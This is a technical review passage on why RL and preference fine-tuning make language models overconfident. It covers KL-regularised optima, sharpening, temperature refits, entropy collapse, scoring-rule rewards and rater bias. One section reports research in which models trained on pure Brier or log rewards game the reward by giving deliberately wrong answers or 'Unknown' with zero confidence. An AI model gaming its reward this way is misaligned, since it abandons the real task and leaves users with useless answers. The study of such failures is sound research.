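$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves it by adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative for each response to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

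where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that no other distribution does as well, it helps to rewrite the objective, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, does:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\big[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\big].$$

The KL term is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that fine-tuning researchers largely rediscovered it.

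For two answers, $Z$ cancels and the odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose a reference model gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%, or odds of 4:1, and A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. In the Bradley-Terry model, this gap means raters prefer A 80% of the time. The new odds are $4 \times 4^{1/\beta} = 4^{1+1/\beta}$, which is 16:1 at $\beta = 1$, so the fine-tuned model gives A a probability of 94%. If the reference model was calibrated, A is still right on only 80% of such questions, so the fine-tuned model is overconfident by 14 percentage points even though the reward is accurate and the optimiser is exact.

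The result depends on both the reward gap and $\beta$. Suppose instead that a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and that the model can't tell which questions are the exceptions where B is right. The average reward is then 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, a gap of 0.6.

| β | Probability of A, reward gap ln 4 | Probability of A, reward gap 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| 1 | 94.1% | 87.9% |
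| 0.5 | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | above 99.99% | 99.94% |

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards.

The odds formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference odds as the prior and the reward term as new evidence. Odds of 16:1 would be justified if the raters had independent evidence for A as strong as the model's own. If the raters know only what was already in the pretraining text, training counts the same evidence twice. Under the same formula, training can also improve calibration. A reference model that gives 60:40 odds but is right 80% of the time is underconfident, and a reward gap of about 0.98 at $\beta = 1$ would move its odds to 80:20.

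### When a single temperature undoes the damage

In one special case the optimum is pure sharpening. Let the reward equal the reference model's own log-probability plus a constant, $r(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + c$. Substituting this into the solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) analyses this kind of reward, in which a model scores responses by the probability it already assigns them. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) calls the result a power distribution and cites studies suggesting that gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks closely resemble sharpening.

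Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalises. Training with this reward therefore has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $\beta/(1+\beta)$, and sampling from the trained model at temperature $1 + 1/\beta$ reverses it. The 80:20 example fits this case because its reward gap, $\ln 4$, equals $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.2$. At $\beta = 1$, training raised the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, and sampling at temperature 2 restores 4:1 by taking the square root of the odds.

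Sharpening also partly explains the third commenter's puzzle. If four options have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%, squaring and renormalising them, as happens at $\beta = 1$, gives about 79%, 20%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The top option is now 19 points too high, but the other three share the decrease, so the second is only 10 points too low. On a four-option test, sharpening would therefore tend to cause larger visible errors at high probabilities than at low ones.

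For one temperature to restore calibration completely, several things must hold:

- The reference model was calibrated to begin with.
- Training reached the exact optimum, with the same $\beta$ throughout.
- The reward rises with the reference log-probability at the same rate on every question. The constant $c$ may differ between questions.
- The answer is a single token.

The correctness reward in the table's last column does not meet the condition on the rate. At $\beta = 1$ it multiplies the log-odds by 1.49 when the reference model is at 60:40, by 1.43 at 80:20 and by 1.31 at 95:5, so no single temperature reverses all three changes exactly, though one would come close. A reward for a confident tone, unrelated to what the model knows, could leave much larger errors after the temperature is adjusted. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired one RLHF model's calibration by adjusting its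 temperature, which is encouraging, but whether real models behave like the special case is an empirical question.

The single-token condition matters because the optimum sharpens the distribution over whole responses, not over meanings. Suppose the reference model gives "Sydney" 40% and splits the other 60% equally among three wordings of "Canberra". Squaring turns the 40% into 0.16 and each 20% into 0.04, so after renormalising, "Sydney" has 57%. The model's most likely answer has changed from Canberra to Sydney only because the correct answer's probability was split among several wordings. Raising the probabilities of whole responses to the inverse power and renormalising would undo this, but an ordinary temperature rescales one token at a time, which is generally equivalent only for single-token answers.

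### Does accuracy-only training end on a single response?

Developers who train models on maths or code often drop the KL penalty and use an automatic checker that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that overconfidence then follows from the objective itself. They state in their first proposition that, without an entropy term, any optimal solution puts probability 1 on a single correct response, including its reasoning.

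As stated, this is false. Suppose a question has two correct solutions. A model that writes each half the time and a model that always writes the first are both always right, so both have the maximum expected accuracy. The proof relies on a linear programming theorem that guarantees at least one optimum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, but other optima can lie elsewhere. According to the paper's own appendix, any distribution over correct trajectories meets the optimality conditions, and its final line covers only optima "attained at an extreme point" (a corner). The proof therefore has to assume that training ends at a corner, which the objective doesn't guarantee.

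With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the exact optimum is a distribution over responses rather than a single response. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, this optimum approaches the reference model's distribution conditioned on the response being correct. Wrong responses lose their probability, and correct ones keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

Dymetman thinks collapse comes from what a network can represent. A model can easily memorise one correct response but may be unable to spread probability over all the correct ones in the right proportions. His example uses three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. His model sees only the previous token, so it can't check the rule directly. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and at $\beta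 = 0.1$ it put 97% on just one of them. Even a model able to represent the ideal distribution collapsed under gradient ascent when $\beta$ was small enough. Dymetman calls the link between small $\beta$ and collapse a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, and his example has only 27 possible sequences, far fewer than a language model can produce. But it makes Ma and colleagues' extra assumption plausible, because it shows that both the network's limits and the search can contribute to collapse.

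A model that collapses completely onto one response isn't necessarily overconfident, because a confidence of 1 is right if the response is correct. Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence still follows. A model's outputs change continuously with its input, so questions close to the training questions will also get a probability near 1, including some that the model gets wrong. Continuity does guarantee a region of high confidence around each of these training questions, but that region may be too small to contain any question a user would ask.

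Ma and colleagues also derive a conflict between raising accuracy and reducing calibration error in an overconfident model. Their proof holds the accuracy target still while confidence moves. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to each response. In the setting of the proof, a small step of size $\eta$ towards higher accuracy changes accuracy and mean confidence by

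$$\Delta\text{acc} = \eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R), \qquad \Delta\text{conf} = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi) = \eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)\,\big(\bar\phi_{\text{correct}} - \bar\phi_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

The difference in the last bracket is at most 1, so mean confidence can't rise faster than accuracy. If correct responses have an average confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8, each point of accuracy adds only a tenth of a point of confidence, and the calibration gap shrinks. The proof keeps $\phi$ fixed, but overconfidence can grow only if $\phi$ changes, as when the model starts to state higher numbers for the same answers.

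The team's measurements are also ambiguous. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems using GRPO with a KL coefficient of zero. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%. Taken at face value, these figures mean the model became slightly less overconfident, because accuracy rose by 15 points and confidence by only about 10.

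Averaged over five maths benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Higher accuracy alone can lower ECE, so Ma and colleagues prefer a variant that counts only the overconfident bins. That variant rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula, it adds up only some of the terms of ECE, so it can't exceed ECE. Both of its reported values do, so the two measures can't have been calculated with the same bins and the formulas given.

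They define confidence as the probability of the whole response, but a 1,000-token solution would need to average about 99.99% per token to reach 0.88, so the figure looks more like a per-token average. The results support a rise in confidence, and the fall in AUROC from 0.796 to 0.749 suggests that confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. But the results don't show that the calibration gap grew.

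### What happens when the reward includes a scoring rule

The participant who replied to Christiano wanted training to act as a proper scoring rule. One way to arrange this is to have the model write down its confidence, so that the reward can depend on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a model for an answer and a number $q$, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. If the answer has a probability $a$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

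$$a - \big[a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2\big] = a^2 - (q-a)^2.$$

For a given answer, the reward is highest when $q = a$, where it equals $a^2$, so better answers get more reward. In the 80:20 case, answering A with "80%" gets 0.64 and answering B with "20%" gets 0.04. The optimal policy is therefore to always answer A with "80%", which is very nearly the "probably A" that Christiano wanted. The scoring rule gives the model a reason to state its confidence accurately, but the probability of the answer token can still go to 1.

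Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without a KL penalty. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many answers were uncertain. The table shows ECE for stated confidence on HotpotQA and averaged over six question sets not used in training.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
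|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone had a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA, which is what a model would get if it claimed to be 100% sure every time. The correctness reward neither encouraged nor discouraged such high confidence, because it doesn't depend on the number stated after the answer. The pretrained model already stated about 93% on average, if it was overconfident in every bin. Adding a Brier term to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it elsewhere.

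Adding the Brier term improved the calibration of the model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues also computed the average token probability inside the answer for the correctness-only model and found an ECE of 0.36, which they attribute to the model settling on an answer while it reasons. They don't report the same measure for the model trained with the Brier term, so it is unclear whether its answer tokens also became better calibrated.

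A proper scoring rule can also favour deliberately wrong answers. With only the Brier penalty, an honest model's expected reward is $-a(1-a)$, which is $-0.16$ for answering A in the 80:20 case. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores zero, which is higher. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and accuracy fell to almost zero with either a pure Brier or a pure log reward. Adding a correctness reward of 1 to the log score isn't enough, because a deliberately wrong answer still scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%. On their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, this combined reward cut accuracy from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones. Some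 responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

Tan and colleagues then compared rewards that give no such incentive. Some penalise overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount, some do the reverse, and Damani and colleagues' Brier reward penalises both equally. Across three small models, stated confidence mostly shifted in the direction that each reward penalised less. Training on correctness alone left the most overconfidence, and the Brier reward produced good calibration on the maths set for which they show full plots. The exception was Qwen3-4B on one maths set, where many responses broke the required format. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of correctness-only training. This is good evidence that the form of the reward affects stated confidence, because the team varied the reward while keeping the optimiser the same for each model.

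It is less clear whether the repair lowers accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, training with Damani and colleagues' reward gave 32.8% accuracy on AIME 2024, against 40.0% for ordinary GRPO with the same request for a confidence number. The theorem shows that the best policy loses no accuracy, but it doesn't cover how quickly training finds that policy. Ma and colleagues reached 41.6% by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens.

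Confidence measured by sampling needs a different kind of reward. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) sampled several responses to each question. They gave correct responses extra reward for agreeing in meaning with the others, and wrong responses extra reward for disagreeing. They computed confidence from how much the responses varied in meaning, and averaged expected calibration error (ECE) over four question sets.

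| Model family | Before training | Correctness reward only | With agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

Correctness-only training hardly changed sampling confidence, which is some evidence against the claim that such training inevitably produces overconfidence. But the Qwen model's accuracy hardly changed either, so its training run may have had little effect on the model overall.

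The agreement reward isn't a proper scoring rule. On a question with two possible answers, where A is right 80% of the time, the expected reward is again $0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$, and the model does best by always saying A. The improvement probably comes from open-ended questions, where a model can spread its wrong guesses over many answers.

The reward has to depend on the probability of the answer itself to keep that probability at 80%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes such a reward to counter lost variety. The method divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome, so the model learns to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With average rewards of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for the other answer, it would say A 80% of the time. If training treats the divisor as fixed during each update, the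 gradient equals that of $0.8\log p + 0.2\log(1-p)$, the log score from the reply to Christiano. The model's answer probabilities would again match its beliefs, but its accuracy would drop from 80% to 68%.

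## Is calibration loss the same thing as entropy collapse?

Pushing an answer's probability towards 1 lowers the entropy of a model's output and makes the model overconfident unless accuracy rises to match. Entropy collapse and calibration loss therefore often appear together. But they are different, because entropy, unlike calibration, doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

### How entropy and calibration can change separately

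Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options. It always gives its top option the same probability and splits the rest equally among the other three. The table shows how it changes over two rounds of training.

| State of the model | Confidence in favourite | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% | 0 | 1.60 bits |
| After learning more answers | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.63 bits |
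| After a right and a wrong option trade places on 30 questions in 100 | 90% | 60% | +0.30 | 0.63 bits |

When the model learns more answers, its entropy falls by more than half, but it stays calibrated because its accuracy rises as much as its confidence. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) likewise classes a shift of probability from failed to successful answers as learning, and uses "collapse" only for a loss of variety among correct solutions. If a model uses four correct methods equally often, their effective number is four, and it falls to one if training leaves a single method, even if accuracy doesn't change.

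When options swap probabilities, the model still gives one option 90% and the other three about 3% each, so its entropy stays the same. But it now gives the 90% to a wrong option far more often. Preference training could have this effect if raters shared a misconception, and a plot of entropy during training would look normal.

A model's confidence could also rise from 60% to 90% while its accuracy stayed at 60%. This is the sharpening described in the previous section, where the same change lowers entropy and makes the model overconfident. For real models, the important question is how much of their calibration loss comes from sharpening.

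### What the entropy-coefficient sweep shows

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports the most direct test so far. Jin, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems, without a KL penalty, and added an entropy term to the objective with a coefficient of −0.001, 0, 0.001 or 0.002. A positive coefficient rewards variety. Entropy collapsed with a coefficient of 0, and the negative coefficient made the collapse worse. A coefficient of 0.001 reduced the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy climb steadily late in training.

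To judge calibration, the team compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses generally had higher probabilities. After GRPO, both probabilities had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. Overconfidence was worst at −0.001, followed by 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and the runs ranked similarly for entropy collapse. Jin and colleagues conclude only that this suggests a potential correlation.

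Four runs could hardly support a stronger claim, and the measure of confidence makes even this one hard to interpret. By definition, the entropy of a model's responses is

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

so the average log-probability of the model's own responses is its entropy with the sign reversed, apart from the choice of prompts and the weight given to long responses. A run with lower entropy will almost automatically look more confident. The two orderings would match even if accuracy had risen enough to keep every run calibrated.

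The narrowing difference between correct and incorrect responses has a similar weakness, because a log-probability can't exceed zero. If the average log-probability is −0.02 and half the responses are correct, the averages for correct and incorrect responses can differ by at most 0.04. The difference therefore has to shrink as entropy approaches zero, but AUROC might not change, because it depends only on ranking. Reporting ECE and AUROC for each run would have settled both points.

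The sweep does show that an entropy term changes how much probability a model puts on its own outputs. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) helps to explain what such a term can do, by splitting the usual KL penalty into two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big].$$

The entropy part rewards variety, and the other part rewards responses that the reference model considers likely. The paper argues that tying both to the same weight lets majority preferences crowd out the rest, which reduces diversity and worsens the calibration of token probabilities. Suppose the entropy part gets its own weight $\gamma$. The optimum is then

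$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\gamma}\,e^{r(y)/\gamma} \propto \pi^*(y)^{\beta/\gamma},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimum of the ordinary objective. Extra weight on entropy thus works like a higher temperature on whole responses. This can undo sharpening, but it never changes which response is most likely, so a wrong answer that training has moved to the top stays there.

Lower entropy and worse calibration may also both result from training moving the model further from its starting point, without either causing the other. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human preferences and found that calibration error grew as training went on, but grew less under a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting point.

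*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's entropy collapsed under DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but rose rapidly once the researchers fixed the numerical precision of their code. Some collapses in earlier studies may therefore have come from rounding errors rather than the training algorithm.

### What one temperature can and cannot repair

A temperature refit estimates how much of a model's miscalibration is plain sharpening. The researcher takes questions with known answers, divides the model's log-probability $z_k$ for each option by a single number $T$, and picks the $T$ with the lowest log loss:

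$$p_T(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad T^* = \arg\min_T\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_T(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is here the correct option for question $i$. The next step is to measure ECE on fresh questions with and without the adjustment. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities. As *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes, people more often set the temperature of a language model by hand, to vary its text. In a refit the temperature comes from labelled data and affects only the confidence numbers. The options keep their order, so accuracy stays the same.

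As in the previous section, a single temperature can reverse sharpening that is equally strong on every question. For the model that went from 60% to 90% confidence with no gain in accuracy, a temperature of about 2.2 returns the top answer to 60% and each other option to 13%.

However, the same temperature also gives an ECE of zero for the model whose options traded places, because it lowers that model's confidence to 60%, which is now its accuracy. The refit doesn't recover the 30 answers in every 100 that the model lost. A low ECE after a refit therefore doesn't prove that training only sharpened the model. The researcher also needs to check whether the adjusted probabilities match the reference model's on each question.

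Errors that differ by topic can go unnoticed in much the same way. Suppose a model gives 90% to its favourite answer on every question, and is right on 90% of history questions and 60% of medical ones. With equal numbers of each, the best temperature is 1.5, which lowers every confidence to 75%. Overall accuracy is also 75%, so ECE over the whole set is zero, but the model is underconfident by 15 points on history and still overconfident by 15 points on medicine. The best temperature makes the average entropy over the options equal the average log loss across the whole set, but the two can still differ on every topic.

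Adjusting the temperature also does little to change stated confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes an attempt to make language models hedge more by sampling at the maximum temperature, but the models still expressed certainty more often than doubt.

### How well temperature works on trained models

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran what they called a quick experiment, adjusting the temperature of their RLHF model, which was trained to be helpful and harmless. The model looked badly miscalibrated on three evaluations, and a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed all three. If training had only sharpened the model's probabilities, this temperature would mean that training had raised each one to the power 2.5, turning odds of 4:1 (80%) into 32:1 (97%).

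The result is good evidence for sharpening because the same temperature worked on three separate tests. If the errors had varied by topic, each topic would probably have needed a different temperature. An earlier finding on gender bias also suggested sharpening, since RLHF models scored much like a pretrained model at a lower temperature. But the result covers only one training method, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

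In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had less success with a single temperature. They added a small network that uses the model's internal state to predict a separate temperature for each token. These temperatures never change the order of the candidate tokens. The training loss raised confidence where the model's top choice was right and pushed the probabilities towards equality where it was wrong. The table gives ECE for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

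| Test | No adjustment | One temperature | One temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

Despite these figures, a different single temperature might still have worked. The team fitted both methods to general instruction-following responses, in which few words give the answer to a question, so the single temperature may have suited ordinary prose better than multiple-choice answer letters. Some of the per-token method's advantage also came from its loss function. With two other loss functions, it left ECE on MMLU at 0.226 and 0.149. On the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, a single temperature cut ECE on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.065, almost as low as the per-token method's 0.061.

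A temperature fitted to exam questions did better in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which tested four open models, one trained with RLHF and three with DPO. The test questions came either from the same three multiple-choice sets as the fitting questions or from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used for fitting. The table shows ECE for each group of questions before any adjustment, with one temperature, and after the paper's own method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which trains the model on the letters of correct answers.

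| Model | Same sets: before | One temperature | CFT | ARC: before | One temperature | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On the familiar question sets, a single temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error. On ARC, it removed 74% for Vicuna but only 12% for OLMo. Sharpening seems to account for a good part of the calibration error, though for some models the right correction depends on the questions. Without the reference models' probabilities, we cannot tell how much of the error removed by temperature was due to sharpening.

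### Preference collapse and the limits of repair

Xiao and colleagues blame the overconfidence on what they call preference collapse. Suppose 80% of raters prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. After preference training, the model often favours the winner by more than the raters did:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x).$$

They argue that this behaviour carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct. This fits the exact optimum in the previous section, which turned an 80% preference into a 94% probability. It probably means that training causes sharpening, raising the probability of the model's preferred option whether that option is right or wrong. The models still chose correct answers more often than chance, with the four of them answering 43% to 63% of the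 familiar questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The experiments test the fix more than they test this explanation. Xiao and colleagues picked these four models because they were poorly calibrated, which weakens their claim that the problem is universal. The official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests.

CFT gave the lowest ECE on the familiar sets and raised accuracy there by one to four points. It also seems to have kept most of the gains from preference training, since GPT-4 preferred the CFT models' responses to the originals' in 46% to 62% of comparisons. But the ECE figures count only the model's favourite option. When Xiao and colleagues measured error over all the options, as Oh and Hwang did, a single temperature beat CFT for all four models on the familiar sets. For OLMo, CFT reduced this error only from 0.087 to 0.080.

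A second version of the method also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, and adds a penalty for calibration error. It raised accuracy on the familiar sets by 17 to 23 points, but its ECE was between 0.047 and 0.099, worse than CFT's in every case. Accuracy on ARC rose by only 2 to 8 points, so much of the gain may depend on how closely the test questions resembled the training questions.

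To explain why the more accurate models were worse calibrated, Xiao and colleagues define a threshold $a^*$, the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. Models below the threshold are in a "calibratable" regime, where they can become calibrated without losing accuracy, while models above it are in a "non-calibratable" regime, where some calibration error must remain. For a reasonably well-trained model with accuracy $a$, they give an upper bound on the ECE of $2|a^* - a|$. If the threshold were 60%, a model with 50% accuracy could have an ECE between 0 and 0.2.

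By definition, a model above the threshold can't have zero calibration error, but whether any such threshold exists below 100% accuracy is an open question. For the ECE of the favourite option, the threshold can't be a purely mathematical limit, because a model that is right on 83% of questions could assign 83% to its favourite every time and have an ECE of zero. If there is a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, it must come from what a network learns during fine-tuning, and an adjustment after training might remove it.

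### The dispute over RLHF and mode collapse

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, an online post by a researcher then at the company Conjecture, did much to spread the belief that preference training narrows a model's output. It described strange behaviour in OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the model gave nearly the same answer every time, often with a probability above 99% on each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older pretrained model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. Text-davinci-002 also favoured the highest number when the prompt described the roll of a fair die.

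In the die example, the correct forecast gives each of the six faces a one-in-six chance, which has an entropy of 2.58 bits, so any model with lower entropy is miscalibrated. But a factual question has one right answer, and a model that knows it should have low entropy.

The post argued that the change was more than a drop in temperature. Sampling at temperature 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it moved away from the stock answer. The model's ranking of the random numbers also looked unrelated to davinci's. That comparison is weak because commenters on a later post identified the model OpenAI had fine-tuned as code-davinci-002, not davinci.

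The researcher originally blamed RLHF in the title, then added a correction and changed it after hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had apparently fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning.

Another researcher at Conjecture tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. It did not show the preference for 97, and across four prompts the pretrained model did not consistently have higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones. The researcher suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps entropy close to its starting value, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. One commenter disagreed, having found it far harder to get text-davinci-003 than text-davinci-002 to write more than one kind of poem. The commenter suspected that token entropy was the wrong measure. It could miss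 this kind of repetition, because a model whose stories all end in a wedding party may vary its wording as much as any other model.

Neither side had a controlled comparison, and a few prompts about random numbers can't show which method narrows output more. The correction does weaken the idea that this narrowing is specific to RLHF. The wedding-party example also matters for calibration, because sampling confidence, which groups answers by meaning, could approach 100% while token entropy hardly changed.

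### A different idea called entropy calibration

Some research uses "calibration" for a property of entropy itself. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model $\hat{p}$ entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on text written by people:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \hat{p}}\big[-\log \hat{p}(\hat{y} \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\big[-\log \hat{p}(y \mid x)\big],$$

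where $p^*$ is the distribution of human text. The left side is how surprising the model's own text is to it on average, and the right side is how surprising it finds human text. A temperature refit brings about the same equality for the options of an exam question.

Entropy calibration is a much weaker condition than answer calibration. Suppose A is the right answer 80% of the time and B the other 20%, and a model gives each of them 50%. Its entropy and log loss are both 1 bit, so it is entropy calibrated, but its probability for A is 30 points too low.

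The two properties can even require opposite corrections. Cao and colleagues had models of up to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages, stories and programs, and found that pretrained models had too much entropy. The excess grew as the text got longer, which they attribute to small errors accumulating as a model continues its own output. Larger models were hardly better on prose but improved on code. Instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy.

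Some loss of entropy during fine-tuning can therefore make long text more coherent, even if the same training makes short answers overconfident. The higher log loss isn't evidence of overconfidence, since preference fine-tuning doesn't train a chat model to continue a Wikipedia passage the way its writers did. Cao and colleagues also prove that making a token less likely when it tends to lead to unpredictable text could in principle lower entropy without raising log loss. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and candidate token.

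## Do raters and their instructions reward overconfidence?

Raters probably do reward overconfidence, though less directly than people often claim. They choose hedged responses slightly less often than unhedged ones, and they overlook many factual errors in text that sounds confident. A model trained on their choices can therefore gain reward by dropping its hedges. The effect of the written instructions is much less clear.

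### What a rater can see and report

The raters for InstructGPT, the fine-tuned GPT-3 described in the first section, saw only the text of the responses they ranked. They could not see the model's token probabilities or how often it would give the same answer if asked again.

A single response can't show whether a model is calibrated. "Probably Canberra" is a good reply if the model is right about as often as "probably" suggests, but a rater who reads it once has no way to check that. Raters could still teach calibration on average if they rewarded hedges on wrong answers strongly enough. Suppose that hedging a correct answer costs the model $g$ in reward, and that hedging an answer the rater knows to be wrong gains it $h$. The rater notices a share $k$ of wrong answers and mistakes the rest for correct ones. If an answer has probability $a$ of being right, adding a hedge changes its expected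 reward by

$$-g + (1-a)\,k\,(g+h).$$

With $g = 1$ and $h = 3$, hedging is worthwhile whenever $a$ is below 75% if the rater notices every error. If the rater notices half of the errors, hedging is worthwhile only when $a$ is below 50%. If the rater notices a quarter or fewer, hedging is never worthwhile, even on an answer that is certain to be wrong. Even a mild dislike of hedging can therefore encourage a lot of overconfidence when raters miss most errors.

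Raters who don't know the answer need some way to report that. OpenAI generally told the InstructGPT raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, and encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. But it dropped the ties before training the reward model. A tie also means that two responses seem equally good, which is different from not knowing which one is true.

### How much do raters dislike hedging?

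*Relying on the Unreliable* traced hedging in finished models back to raters' choices. The researchers asked nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families 284 MMLU questions, using 49 prompts. They counted strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and weakeners, such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure".

When the prompt asked only for an answer, about 5% of responses contained a phrase expressing certainty (a strengthener) or uncertainty (a weakener). Across the other 48 prompts, most of which asked the model to express its certainty, 20% of responses contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time, and answers with a weakener 32%. The phrases were somewhat informative, but 53% accuracy is far below what "I'm certain" implies.

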